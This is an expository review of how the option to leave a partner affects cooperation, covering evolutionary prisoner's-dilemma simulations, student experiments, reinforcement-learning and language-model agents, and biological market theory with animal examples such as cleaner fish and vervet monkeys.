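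The simulation had 400 players and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Players died at random, and newcomers usually copied strategies in proportion to how much those strategies earned. When players could expect to live for five rounds, cooperation almost vanished. With an expected lifetime of 50 rounds, cooperation took hold from all eight starting populations, each made up of a single strategy. With 20 rounds, the population could settle into either state, and in the cooperative one about 68% of pairs were two cooperators.

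Out-for-Tat was the most common strategy in the cooperative state, but defectors never disappeared. They could still exploit a cooperator and move on, though they had trouble finding another, because pairs of cooperators stay together and defectors crowd the pool of players looking for partners. According to the model's formulas, if players live for 20 rounds on average and new strategies appear extremely rarely, defectors make up about 9% of the population but 39% of the pool. A defector then averages 2.8 a round, the same as a cooperator, instead of the 4 it would get if every stranger cooperated.

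Izquierdo and colleagues also varied how often newcomers picked a strategy at random. When 5% did, cooperation always died out in their equations if the expected lifetime was below 9 rounds, and always prevailed if it was 38 rounds or more. When only 1% did, the expected lifetime had to be at least 182 rounds for cooperation to always prevail. A population stuck in defection presumably takes longer to escape when fewer cooperative newcomers arrive. Delays in finding a new partner did not weaken the result, because defectors change partners more often and so lose more time.

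The short list of strategies matters more. Suppose a new player defects in the first round, stays if her partner also defected and stayed, and cooperates from then on. She does exactly as well as the existing defectors against everyone else, and better when she meets another player like herself. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge that such players could displace the defectors and destabilize the mixture. They also prove that, when players live long enough and any strategy is possible, no finite mixture of strategies can withstand every sequence of newcomers.

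### The net effect

Graser and colleagues studied whether leaving raises or lowers cooperation when players can use almost any strategy, including retaliation. They represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a simple machine with numbered states. In each state, the player cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's last move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The automaton returns to its first state with every new partner. The player can't leave in that state, so each pair plays at least one round. Random mutations add, remove or change states, so strategies of any complexity can evolve.

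Graser and colleagues compared simulations in which automata could leave their partners with simulations in which they could not. The population had 100 players. They ran the comparison for every combination of b from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.1 and δ from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.02, with c fixed at 1. Strategies with higher earnings produced more offspring, and there was about one mutation for every 250 offspring.

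Cooperation was at least as common with leaving as without it for every combination, and 42% higher when averaged over the whole grid. This is a relative increase, not a gain of 42 percentage points, and even the most favourable combination averaged only 78.5% cooperation. The figure also depends on ending the grid at b = 6. According to Graser and colleagues, the difference would be larger with an end at b = 5 and a bit smaller with one at b = 7. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. The direction also held under several changes to the way mutations worked.

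The simulations keep the assumptions that make leaving most dangerous, but no player in them ever defects by mistake. A single mistake could end a good partnership if the partner's rule is to leave after a defection, whereas a forgiving partner could overlook it and stay. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd (2025) study such mistakes in *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave*.

### Why punishing by leaving can work better

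Retaliation hurts a cheat more than leaving does, so it is not obvious why leaving should help. Graser and colleagues compare two rules that both begin with one round of defection and then cooperate. They differ only in what the player does if the partner defects after that first round. The leaver goes to find a new partner, while the retaliator stays and defects forever.

Their payoff formulas give the following earnings per round for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, when the only other players are ones who always defect and never leave:

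| Defectors in the population | Cooperative rule | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost none** | Leave | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| **Almost none** | Retaliate | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| **Half** | Leave | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| **Half** | Retaliate | 0.72 | 0.24 |

When defectors are rare, retaliating deters them better than leaving does. A defector who meets a retaliator is stuck with a partner who will never cooperate again, while one who meets a leaver is free to exploit someone else. When half the population defects, leavers outscore defectors by more than retaliators do. Leavers spend about 74% of their rounds with other leavers, because those pairs last while their pairs with defectors soon end. Retaliators stay with their first partner, so they spend only half their rounds with other retaliators.

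The leavers' advantage comes from assortment, which means that cooperators interact with each other more often than they would by chance. Agents don't have to recognise cooperators in advance, because bad partnerships end and good ones continue. Assortment also lets cooperation recover when cooperators make up a smaller share of the population. By the same formulas, leavers start to outearn defectors once they make up about 5% of the population, while retaliators need 12.5%.

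Assortment matters because cooperation in these simulations repeatedly collapses and returns. When everyone cooperates after the opening round, no one has reason to punish. Players who have lost the ability to punish therefore earn as much as everyone else and can become common by chance. If a defector then arrives, it can exploit these tolerant players and may take over.

Leavers make this takeover less likely. They keep sending defectors back to the pool until the defectors settle with partners who tolerate them. These tolerant players bear most of the damage and become rarer, which leaves the population better protected against the next defector. This benefit requires mutations to be frequent enough for all three kinds of player to coexist. If each new kind dies out or takes over before the next one appears, populations of leavers and retaliators are equally easy to invade in this way.

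Leaving also does better than retaliating when the two rules compete directly. A player who leaves a defector risks wasting another round of cooperation on a new one, so retaliating is better if almost everyone in the pool defects. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, retaliating is better only when defectors make up more than 91% of the pool, and at that point defectors earn more than both leavers and retaliators. Graser and colleagues prove that, for all values of b and δ, leavers earn more than retaliators whenever cooperation is spreading.

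### A quicker way out of universal defection

Leaving also raises average cooperation by shortening the periods in which everyone defects. During these periods, a player who defects and leaves earns the same as one who defects and stays, because any new partner would also defect. Players who leave can therefore become common by chance.

Now suppose a new kind of player appears, who defects in the first round, then stays, and cooperates if her partner has stayed too. Almost everyone she meets leaves after one round, so she never cooperates with them. When she meets another player like herself, both stay and begin to cooperate. Staying works as a signal between them, and sending it does not lower their payoff. The new players average δ(b − c) a round with one another, against 0 for everybody else, so they can spread however small δ is.

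Without the option to leave, the usual way out of universal defection is harder. Players who return cooperation but never offer it first must become common by chance before players who do offer it can spread. δ must also be high enough for later rounds to make up for what the first cooperators lose in the opening round. In simulations that Graser and colleagues ran at δ = 0.9, populations escaped universal defection sooner on average when players could leave. Defect-and-leave makes this faster escape possible, even though it also makes immediate cooperation impossible.

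## What people and artificial agents do when they can leave

The option to leave raised cooperation in the evolutionary simulations of Graser and colleagues. When researchers gave students a similar option, the students cooperated less than those in fixed pairs, but they still cooperated far more than students who met a new partner every round.

### Students who could end a partnership

In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) divided 264 undergraduates in Beijing into five groups. The students played a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, anonymously and for money. In four groups, a computer split up each pair with probability 1/6 after every round, so a pair could last six rounds on average. In one of these four, only the computer could end a pair. In the other three, either player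 could also end it, and anyone without a partner got a random new one for the next round. The fifth group changed partners every round.

| Who could end a pair | Cooperation, first 60 rounds | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the computer** | 72% | 64% | 80% |
| **The computer or either player** | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| **Nobody: new partner every round** | 32% | 39% | 28% |

The differences between the three averages are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because only one group played under each of the two comparison designs, and members of a group influence one another.

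When students could leave, most followed a loose version of Out-for-Tat. They chose to stay 92% of the time after their partner had just cooperated and 53% of the time after their partner had just defected. About 85% of students were clearly more likely to leave a defector than a cooperator, and only 3% did the reverse. Students chose to break up 10% of pairs in which both had cooperated, 56% of pairs in which only one had, and 67% of pairs in which both had defected.

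In mixed pairs, the defector reportedly chose to leave about as often (35%) as the cooperator did (33%), which would mean that some students defected and then left. These two figures may be unreliable, because the breakdown by pair doesn't fit the totals. It implies that cooperators stayed with a defector 67% of the time and that defectors did so 57% of the time, so the overall rate can't be as low as the reported 53%.

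Zhang and colleagues also built a model in which everyone leaves a defector immediately and only outside events separate two cooperators. If ρ is the chance of such a separation after each round, cooperators and defectors can coexist permanently when

ρ < (b − c)²/(b + c)².

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 1/4, and the experiment's 1/6 is below it. The model then predicts a stable population with 82% cooperators, as long as they make up more than about 18% at the start. The students reached only 56%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to students who stayed with defectors. Some of them defected in return, and others kept cooperating, perhaps hoping to win their partner over.

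Fixed pairs did better still because they had good conditions for reciprocity. The chance of another round was 5/6, far above the 1/3 that grim trigger requires with these payoffs, and a cheat could not escape retaliation by leaving. Graser and colleagues found that leaving helped even under such conditions, but partly because cooperation recovered faster after it collapsed. Among the students in fixed pairs, cooperation never collapsed. Sixty rounds is also short compared with the time strategies took to turn over in the simulations.

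### Leaving without a new partner

The students in Beijing who left could expect a new partner, whom they could exploit if they wanted to. In *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016), players who left did not get a new partner. Two people ran a joint project that either succeeded or failed in each round, and each saw the result but not the other's move. If both cooperated, the project succeeded 98% of the time and each earned $1.47 on average. If both defected, it succeeded 10% of the time and each earned $1.15. Either player could end the partnership, and both then received a fixed outside payoff in every remaining round.

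Players cooperated more and earned more when they could leave for a low outside payoff than when nobody could leave, even though they rarely left. They began to leave much more often once the outside payoff exceeded $1, the least a defector could earn in a round. Two defectors who stayed together averaged $1.15, so leaving for slightly more than $1 lost money and did not make anyone more cooperative. Raising the outside payoff further reduced the loss from each departure but barely changed the cooperation rate.

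The split of the outside payoff between the two players had a much larger effect. When the player who ended the partnership got the bigger share, most players ended it at the first opportunity. When the abandoned player got the bigger share, players left less often and retaliated more within the partnership, but pairs that had begun to defect were less likely to return to cooperation. In a third version, an arbitrator gave more to whichever player had cooperated more, which produced very high cooperation and the highest earnings of any version.

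### Learning agents that see a newcomer's last move

Artificial agents can also learn when to leave. An agent using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, estimates the total reward that follows each action in each situation it can distinguish. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate.

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, trained 20 agents on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each training episode had 20 rounds. Before each round, an agent saw its partner's last move and decided whether to stay. If either agent left, both went into a pool for random rematching. Each agent then saw its current partner's last move, even if that move had been against another agent, and chose whether to cooperate.

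In the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect and changed partners often. Over the next few thousand, they learned either to leave defectors and stay with cooperators, or to stay with everyone. They began to cooperate only after that, either always or by tit-for-tat. Nearly 80% cooperated by episode 100,000, and cooperation levelled off at about 85%. Agents that met a random partner every round quickly learned to defect.

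The agents learned Out-for-Tat first because it is easier to learn than tit-for-tat. Staying with a cooperator is a good choice whether an agent plans to cooperate or defect, and it loses little by leaving a defector. Once many agents follow this rule, cooperators are paired with each other more often, which makes cooperation more rewarding. Leung and Turrini also ran a version in which every agent had to follow Out-for-Tat from the start. Mutual defection declined sooner, but cooperation again ended up above 80%, so having to learn the rule mainly delayed cooperation.

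These agents could not fully escape their past by leaving, because each new partner saw their last move. Suppose all the others play tit-for-tat. An agent that defects and leaves gets 5, but its next partner sees the defection and defects too. If the agent cooperates in that round, it gets 0, but the following partner will cooperate and it can defect again. Alternating like this averages 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If it keeps defecting instead, it gets 1 a round after the first.

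### Staying with a defector

Some of Leung and Turrini's agents stayed with partners who defected. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini call this loyalty in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (2024), and study it in a network of 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. An agent makes the same move towards all its neighbours, and changes that move by imitating neighbours, preferably those who earn more. It uses Q-learning only to decide whether to keep or cut a tie. After a cut, one of the two agents gets a new neighbour at random.

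In the hardest prisoner's dilemma tested, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, more than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat early on, but this did not guarantee cooperation. Defectors earn more at first, so if agents copy moves often and change ties rarely, defection spreads before cooperators can leave. An agent that cuts a tie is then likely to get another defector, and some agents go back to staying with whoever they have. If ties change quickly enough compared with moves, cooperators leave defectors in time, nearly all agents keep Out-for-Tat, and the whole population cooperates.

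"Loyalty" is therefore too generous a word for agents that stay because they expect no better elsewhere. The paper's title also suggests a simpler causal relationship than its results support, since staying becomes common again after defection has taken hold. Leung and colleagues conclude that the leaving rule and cooperation develop together, and that neither causes the other on its own.

Imposing Out-for-Tat from the start let cooperation succeed even when ties changed more slowly, particularly when agents had many neighbours. But when ties changed very fast, the imposed rule reduced cooperation. Everyone cut off the defectors, who ended up in isolated pairs. The model doesn't let an agent drop its only neighbour, so these defectors were stuck with each other and had no cooperator to imitate.

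The payoffs also matter. Leung and colleagues also tested games in which cooperating with a defector is better than mutual defection. In the extreme case, a cooperator earns as much from a defector as from another cooperator, so it has no reason to leave. Many agents learned to stay with everyone, and cooperation settled at about 80%.

### Learning agents that know nothing about newcomers

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) again trained 20 Q-learning agents with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and 20 rounds per episode, but removed the information that had followed agents from one partner to the next. An agent therefore knew nothing about a new partner. It had one rule for their first round together and another for later rounds, when it could respond to the partner's previous move. After each round, it decided whether to stay, and this decision could also differ between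 the first round and later ones.

| Training episodes | First round with a new partner | Later rounds with the same partner |
|---|---|---|
| **0–100** | Agents learn to defect, and then to stay | No settled rule; frequent changes of partner |
| **100–10,000** | Defection continues | More defection; agents leave defectors, or leave everyone |
| **10,000–100,000** | Defection continues | Out-for-Tat becomes the main leaving rule |
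| **100,000–1 million** | Defection continues | Always cooperating and tit-for-tat overtake defection |
| **After 1 million** | Agents defect and stay | Mostly cooperation, with Out-for-Tat or always staying |

The agents had learned a short trust-building phase that nobody had programmed. They stayed with a partner who defected in the first round, which Out-for-Tat would forbid, because leaving would only mean starting again with another defector. Some learned the opposite of Out-for-Tat for the first round, leaving a partner who had cooperated and staying with one who had defected. This amounts to defect-and-leave against anyone who opens with cooperation.

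Without the option to leave, agents who met a random partner every round quickly learned to defect. When agents could leave, cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes and stayed there. Defection in the first round with a new partner may account for much of the other 25%. Partner changes levelled off at around 25% per round, and if a quarter of the agents face a new partner each round and nearly all of them open by defecting, cooperation can't rise much above 75%.

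Surprisingly, one opening round of defection was enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose everyone else defects once with each new partner and then cooperates. An honest player who keeps the same partner for all 20 rounds earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58. A cheat who also defects in the second round and then leaves earns 1 + 5 every two rounds, or 60 in total. Russell and colleagues note that no cooperative equilibrium with such a short sequence exists in a two-player version of this game, where a deviation sends the pair back to the first round. But the cheat earns 60 only if it meets a cooperator every time. In a representative run, the cooperators were eventually all paired with one another, and the remaining defectors could exploit only other defectors.

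Giving the agents a separate rule for the second round, so that they had three stages instead of two, lowered cooperation to about 60% after 10 million episodes. Most agents now defected in the first two rounds and cooperated from the third. By the arithmetic above, this deters cheating better, because a cheat earns 1 + 1 + 5 every three rounds, an average of about 2.3, while an honest player who never changes partner averages 2.8. But each change of partner now leads to two rounds of defection instead of one. This lowers the largest possible share of cooperative rounds from 90% to 80% if partnerships last ten rounds on average, and from 75% to 50% if they last four.

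Russell and colleagues instead emphasise that the larger set of rules is harder to learn. An agent has to distinguish 11 situations rather than 7. Because the population contains so many combinations of rules and partners change often, agents struggle to tell a rule that brings steady rewards from one that others can exploit. An agent also learns about the third stage only from partnerships that survive the first two rounds. The two explanations are compatible, and separating them would take further tests. Russell and colleagues call for a more thorough check of whether three-stage agents could cooperate as much under other settings.

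Both this experiment and Leung and Turrini's compare agents that can leave their partners with agents that get a new random partner every round. In Beijing, students who could leave also cooperated more than students given a new random partner every round, but less than students in fixed pairs. The learning experiments had no fixed pairs. They show that the option to leave can restore cooperation when partners change, but not whether the agents would have cooperated more if they could not leave at all.

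### Language models that can end a match

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) let language-model agents end a match after any round and move on to a new opponent. Each tournament had six players, all using the same small open-weight model. Each player's budget of rounds was too small to play every match to its full length, so rounds spent on a poor partner left fewer for a better one. They labeled the two moves "action a" and "action b" in the prompts to avoid suggesting that either was right. They set the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0, although the paper's payoff table gives 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a cheated cooperator.

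Tonini and Galke tested whether competition between groups makes agents more cooperative. In one version, players played against everyone and tried to maximise their own score. In another, they were split into two teams of three, played only against the opposing team and tried to maximise their team's score. In the combined version, they were split into teams but played against everyone, and tried to maximise both their own score and their team's. The table shows how often each model cooperated, with the rate for first rounds against unidentified opponents in brackets.

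| Model | Individual scores | Team competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| **Phi4** | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| **Cogito** | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Players could end matches in all three versions, so none of these differences measures the effect of leaving. They reflect the players' goals and whom they met. In the combined version, for example, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, and Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated more with teammates than with opponents. Tonini and Galke suspect that Cogito behaved differently because it understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and the state of play.

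The first-round figures are more informative about leaving. In eight of the nine cases, the models cooperated more in first rounds than they did overall, and in the ninth the two rates were equal. The Q-learning agents of Russell and colleagues instead defected at first and cooperated later. Agents that cooperate in first rounds are easy to exploit by defecting and then leaving. When playing for individual scores, Cogito cooperated in 61% of first rounds. Against opponents like that, a player who defected in the first round and then left each time would average 5 × 0.61 + 1 × 0.39, or about 3.4 a round, compared with 3 for each of two steady cooperators. A six-player tournament limits this strategy because it has only five opponents to exploit, but an open marketplace could offer many more.

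The learning experiments are a poor guide to whether language models would adapt. Russell and colleagues' agents learned from rewards after every episode, and cooperation spread only after more than 100,000 episodes. Tonini and Galke did not train their language models further, so the models could adjust only by using the match history and plans in their prompts.

Many language models also appear to respond weakly to the prospect of meeting a partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with shuffled ones. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Among the models, Gemma had the largest drop, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners, rising from 28% to 50%. *CoopEval* similarly found that the probability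 of further rounds made little difference to how much its models cooperated.

The threat of being left can deter an agent only if it takes future rounds into account. If a model does not, the option to leave may still protect its partners without making the model more cooperative. Results also depend heavily on the model version and the set-up, as the rates for Qwen models were 22% in one of Tonini and Galke's tournaments and 100% in the later comparison. Isolating the effect of leaving would require a comparison that keeps both the model version and the set-up the same.

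No study from 2026 appears to have given the same language models the same two-player game with and without the option to leave. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) lets agents add or remove connections in a public goods game, which combines leaving with choosing new partners. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses prompts that tell each player that neither side can end the interaction or leave. An experimenter could replace that instruction with a working option to leave and keep the rest of the game unchanged.

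## Competing to be chosen: biological markets and generosity

In most of the models of leaving, an agent that drops a bad partner takes whoever comes next. An agent that can compare several candidates before dealing with any of them is in a stronger position, because each candidate has to offer at least as much as its rivals. Biological market theory describes this competition. Its basic form has two classes of trader, each with something the other wants, such as plants that offer nectar and insects that carry pollen. Members of one class choose among members of the other, and the terms of trade depend on how many of each are looking for a partner.

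Noë and Hammerstein set out the theory in two papers, published in 1994 and 1995. They began with cases in which traders can't take what they want by force or chase rivals away, so they can compete only by making better offers. The 1994 paper also left out cheating, which isn't always possible. A plant that grows food bodies to attract ants, for example, can't take the food back once the ants have arrived to defend the plant. Cheating matters in many other relationships, but leaving it out makes it easier to see what competition does by itself.

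### How scarcity changes the terms

Suppose a service is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a supplier 2 to provide. A deal creates a gain of 8, and any price between 2 and 10 leaves both sides better off. With one buyer and one supplier, these numbers don't determine where in that range the price falls.

When a second, identical supplier joins, the two compete on price. If the first asks for 6, the second can ask for 5 and get the deal. The first can then ask for 4, and so on until the price is close to 2. With two buyers and one supplier, the buyers outbid each other and the price rises towards 10.

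| | Price | Buyer who gets the deal gains | Supplier who gets the deal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One buyer, one supplier** | Between 2 and 10 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| **One buyer, two suppliers** | About 2 | About 8 | About 0 |
| **Two buyers, one supplier** | About 10 | About 0 | About 8 |

The total gain is 8 in every row, so competition changes only who gets it. How far the price moves depends on how good the rival is. If the second supplier's cost were 5, the first could win the deal by asking for slightly less than 5, and would keep almost 3.

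Animals and plants rarely have prices, but they can vary how much they provide. Noë and Hammerstein illustrate this with two invented species, a snake that guards a nest in the desert and a bird that lays eggs there and shades the nest with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird grows its tail before it seeks a place in the nest. If it gets one, it can raise six young, minus one if its tail is short or three if it is long.

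If there is only one bird, the snake does better to accept it whatever its tail, so the bird grows a short one. If there are two, the snake picks the longer tail, or picks at random if they are equal. Each bird's expected payoff is then:

| | Other bird has a short tail | Other bird has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tail** | 2 | −1 |
| **Long tail** | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the birds. Each does better with a long tail whatever the other does, but both end up with 0 instead of 2. The snake gets six surviving eggs instead of four. A bird that grows a long tail is defecting on its rival but being generous to the snake. Anyone who measured only how much the birds provide would conclude that choice had improved cooperation, and would miss that it left both birds worse off.

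In larger markets, the ratio of suppliers to buyers decides whether extra effort pays. Suppose a deal is worth x to a supplier, who can make a poor product at a cost of c₁ or a good one at a higher cost of c₂, and that buyers can compare a few suppliers at almost no cost. In Noë and Hammerstein's model, making the poor product remains stable until suppliers outnumber buyers by a ratio of about

(x − c₁)/(x − c₂).

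With x = 10, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 4, this is 8/6, or four suppliers for every three buyers. Below that ratio, even a supplier of the poor product finds a buyer most of the time, so a slightly better chance of finding one isn't worth the extra cost.

Observations of animals fit the predicted direction. In an experiment that Noë describes, researchers gave one low-ranking female vervet monkey the ability to open a container of apple pieces for her whole group. The other monkeys soon groomed her much more relative to how much she groomed them. When a second female could also open a container, the first one's advantage fell about half-way back to its starting level within a few trials. The two suppliers in the example above would lose their advantage entirely, but they faced a single buyer who could play them off against each other, while here a whole group wanted what the two monkeys could provide.

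Female baboons like to handle other females' babies, and usually have to groom the mother first. They groom for longer when the group has fewer babies. A female ranking below the mother also has to groom for longer than one ranking above her. Noë expects biological market theory to predict which way rates of exchange will move when supply or demand changes, but doubts that it can predict the exact rates.

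### Cleaner fish and their clients

The experiment with two plates imitated a decision that cleaner fish face on the reef. *The Ubiquitous Influence of Partner Choice* (Bshary and Noë, 2003) reviews observations from the Red Sea that compare residents, which are clients that can reach only one cleaner, with clients that can choose among several.

When a resident and a client with a choice invited the same cleaner at once, the cleaner went to the client with a choice in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners also left a resident to serve a client with a choice 51 times, but left a client with a choice to serve a resident only once. The client with a choice got priority even in the 21 of the 66 cases where it was the smaller fish, so size alone does not seem to explain the preference, although larger fish carry more parasites for the cleaner to eat.

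Clients that can choose between cleaners do switch after being ignored. Researchers followed 13 long-nosed parrotfish, which can visit several cleaners, for up to two hours each. After a cleaner had served it, a typical fish returned to the same cleaner for its next cleaning 60% of the time. After a cleaner had ignored it in favour of another client, the typical figure was 0%. A cleaner that keeps such a client waiting loses a meal, whereas a resident client, which has no other cleaner to visit, has to come back later.

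Clients also want cleaners to eat their parasites, but cleaners often bite off mucus and scales instead, which makes the client jolt. Parrotfish went elsewhere for their next cleaning about 90% of the time after a bite. Residents can't switch cleaners, and in more than 60% of cases they chased the cleaner. Chasing almost always ended the cleaning, but when the same two fish next met, the client typically did not jolt at all, compared with an average of about five jolts per 100 seconds. Punishment therefore improved the service that cleaner gave that client. A client that switches goes to a different cleaner, so the first one has no chance to treat it better.

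Market theory predicts that residents should be bitten more, since they cannot switch cleaners. Bshary and Noë report that residents did jolt more on average, but not significantly more when species of similar size were compared. They conclude that punishing a cleaner works about as well as switching to another. In his 2016 review, Noë cites the same original study for the opposite result, that clients with a choice get fewer bites than residents of the same size. The evidence that choice gets clients served sooner is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gets them better treatment. Predators hardly ever jolted, whether or not they had a choice of cleaners, presumably because they could eat a cleaner that bit them.

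A fish also gains little from having several cleaners within reach if it can't leave when it wants to. Two species that can choose among cleaners sometimes visit them in large schools. Fish in these schools jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 times for fish of the same species that came alone. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school stays as long as the school does, even if the cleaner bites it.

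In another experiment, researchers moved cleaners a few hundred metres along the coast. Clients with a choice of cleaners treated the newcomers normally. Resident clients, which had only one cleaner, often fled from the newcomers or chased them for no visible reason. The cleaners avoided biting them and stroked them with their fins in about 80% of encounters, which takes time they could have spent feeding. Residents and cleaners had to build a relationship because they would keep dealing with each other. In the models of free exit, by contrast, partners need a trust-building phase because they can leave. On the reef, the opening phase seems to let a client that is stuck with one cleaner show that it will punish.

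### When choosiness and cooperation rise together

In the markets described so far, one side chooses and the other competes, but members of the same species may do both. John McNamara and colleagues at the University of Bristol published a model of this in 2008. As MindBlog's *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (2008) describes it, each individual inherits two traits that are fixed for life, the effort it puts into benefiting its partner and the least effort it will accept from a partner. Individuals don't adjust their effort in response to what a partner does, so there is no retaliation. According to Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation*, a player can stay or leave after each round, and players who separate get new partners at random.

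In a population where everyone gives little and accepts any partner, mutation keeps producing a few individuals who give more and a few who give less. Those who refuse the least generous partners can then do better than those who accept them, so choosiness spreads. As a result, individuals who give little keep losing their partners and having to search again. This makes it worthwhile to give more, so average generosity rises, which favors even choosier individuals. The standard for an acceptable partner can therefore rise over time, unlike the fixed standard of an Out-for-Tat player.

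This feedback needs variation among partners. Suppose an individual's partner gives it 3 a round, it loses 4 by searching for a new one, and a new partner gives 5 on average. Leaving gains it 2 a round, so leaving is worthwhile if more than two rounds remain. If every possible partner gave 3, leaving would never be worthwhile, however long the individual lived. Choosiness would then have no advantage, and giving more would not attract partners. In the model of McNamara and colleagues, the level of cooperation depends critically on how much variation mutation maintains.

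Partner choice also depends on how long relationships and lives last. According to Lab News' *Want to keep your partner*, individuals should leave only if better partners are available and the new relationship will last long enough to be worth the search. In Yam's account, cooperation and choosiness rise together when individuals play many rounds, which corresponds to a long life.

Search costs give everyone a reason to be generous, because they fall most heavily on individuals whose partners keep dropping them. But when these costs are too high, nobody leaves and stingy individuals keep their partners. In the example of the buyer with two suppliers, suppose she has to spend 3 to reach the second one and learn its price. If she expects both to charge the same, she won't look, so either supplier can raise its price without losing her, even though the other is still available.

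Noë and Hammerstein's model has a similar result. When buyers meet suppliers one at a time and each further meeting substantially reduces the buyer's payoff, a market in which suppliers make little effort and buyers accept anything is stable at almost any ratio of suppliers to buyers. A market in which suppliers make a high effort and buyers insist on it is also stable if suppliers are in surplus and a further search reduces the buyer's payoff by less than the difference in value between a good product and a poor one. Two markets with identical conditions can therefore end up with very different levels of effort, depending on how suppliers and buyers behaved at the start.

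Some caterpillars feed ants with nectar in return for protection. Species whose eggs lie in clusters near the ants' nests, where ants can easily compare the caterpillars, produce much more nectar than species that live alone and further away. Noë and Hammerstein take this as support for their model. But the clustered caterpillars mostly belong to species that depend on ants to survive, and they may produce more nectar for that reason instead.

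### Plenty of partners, nothing to do

Cooperation can require a resource as well as a partner, as a joint hunt requires prey, but most models of partner choice assume that finding a partner is enough. In *Nothing better to do*, Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021) simulated 100 individuals who could move without restriction or penalty among sites that each held a resource. Each individual used a small evolving neural network to rate the sites, taking into account how many others were there and how cooperative they had been, and went to the one it rated highest.

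Two individuals at a site were the ideal number. If x is an individual's effort and y its partner's, its payoff in such a pair was

5x + 5y − x²/2.

Each partner does best by putting in an effort of 5, whatever the other does, but the pair does best when both put in 10. Two partners who each put in 5 get 37.5 each, and two who each put in 10 get 50 each. If one puts in 5 and the other 10, the one who put in 5 gets 62.5 and the other gets 25, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma.

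Cooperation beyond the selfish level evolved only if there were at least 50 sites, or one for every two individuals. With fewer sites there were always too many individuals at each, and a third individual cut everybody's payoff by about 39%, so nobody gained by being generous to attract partners. Adding more potential partners made this worse. Cooperation also failed to evolve when the ideal number at a site was three or more, because a single individual then had little effect on how attractive its site was.

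Ecoffet and colleagues offer this as a reason why researchers have found no sign that chimpanzees or pack-hunting carnivores hunt together to attract partners. The problem doesn't arise in mating or cleaning, where the partner is itself the resource. The explanation is plausible, but the simulation can't show that a shortage of prey, rather than something else about these species, keeps partner choice from working.

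### Do people give more to be picked?

Hammerstein and Noë credit the biologist Gilbert Roberts with the term "competitive altruism", which means competing to be seen as the most generous person and so become a preferred partner. This works only if people prefer generous partners and gain more from a good partnership than they give up by being more generous.

Barclay and Willer (2007) had people play a cooperative game for money. People gave more when someone could pick them as a partner afterwards than when no one could, and the most generous were picked more often. Sylwester and Roberts (2010) reported that cooperators benefited when people could choose partners by reputation. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) lists both studies among experiments in which people tended to choose the most cooperative candidates and gradually left out those who contributed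 less than others.

How much a candidate gains from generosity depends on how well choosers can see it. Suppose two candidates compete for a partnership worth 8. If they look equally generous, each has an even chance of being chosen, which is worth 4. If one visibly gives more and is certain to be chosen, it gains another 4, so it can give up to 4 extra without losing out. If the chooser can only recognise the more generous candidate well enough to pick it 60% of the time, the gain falls to 0.8. If the rival gives just as much, the chances are even again and neither candidate benefits from its extra giving. Generous candidates can therefore do better than they would by matching a stingy rival, even while the competition leaves candidates worse off as a group.

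People seem to be reasonably good at judging others they know. Baumard and colleagues describe a study of 122 pupils in six school classes. The pupils first divided money anonymously between themselves and somebody else. The researchers then asked them, without warning, to guess what their classmates had done. They guessed better than chance, and best about their friends and the classmates they disliked. The more generous pupils also tended to be friends with one another. Partner choice would produce this pattern, but friends may also have made each other more generous. People dealing with strangers have to rely on other information, such as reputation.

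People value wealth as well as generosity in a partner. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) asked people to choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared. If two partners were equally fair, people usually chose the richer one. But they preferred a poor partner who shared fairly to a rich one who was stingy, especially when the partners' wealth was likely to change. *Wealth or generosity?* (Kawamura and Barclay, 2025) finds that people choose by whichever of the two varies more. Variation plays the same role in the model of McNamara and colleagues. If all candidates are about equally generous, a chooser learns little by comparing their generosity, and a candidate can more easily stand out in some other way.

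Competition over generosity can also have unpleasant effects. Barclay's *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (2013) points out that people judge someone's generosity against that of their rivals, so a person can improve their position by giving unneeded help, or by attacking or suppressing others' helpfulness.

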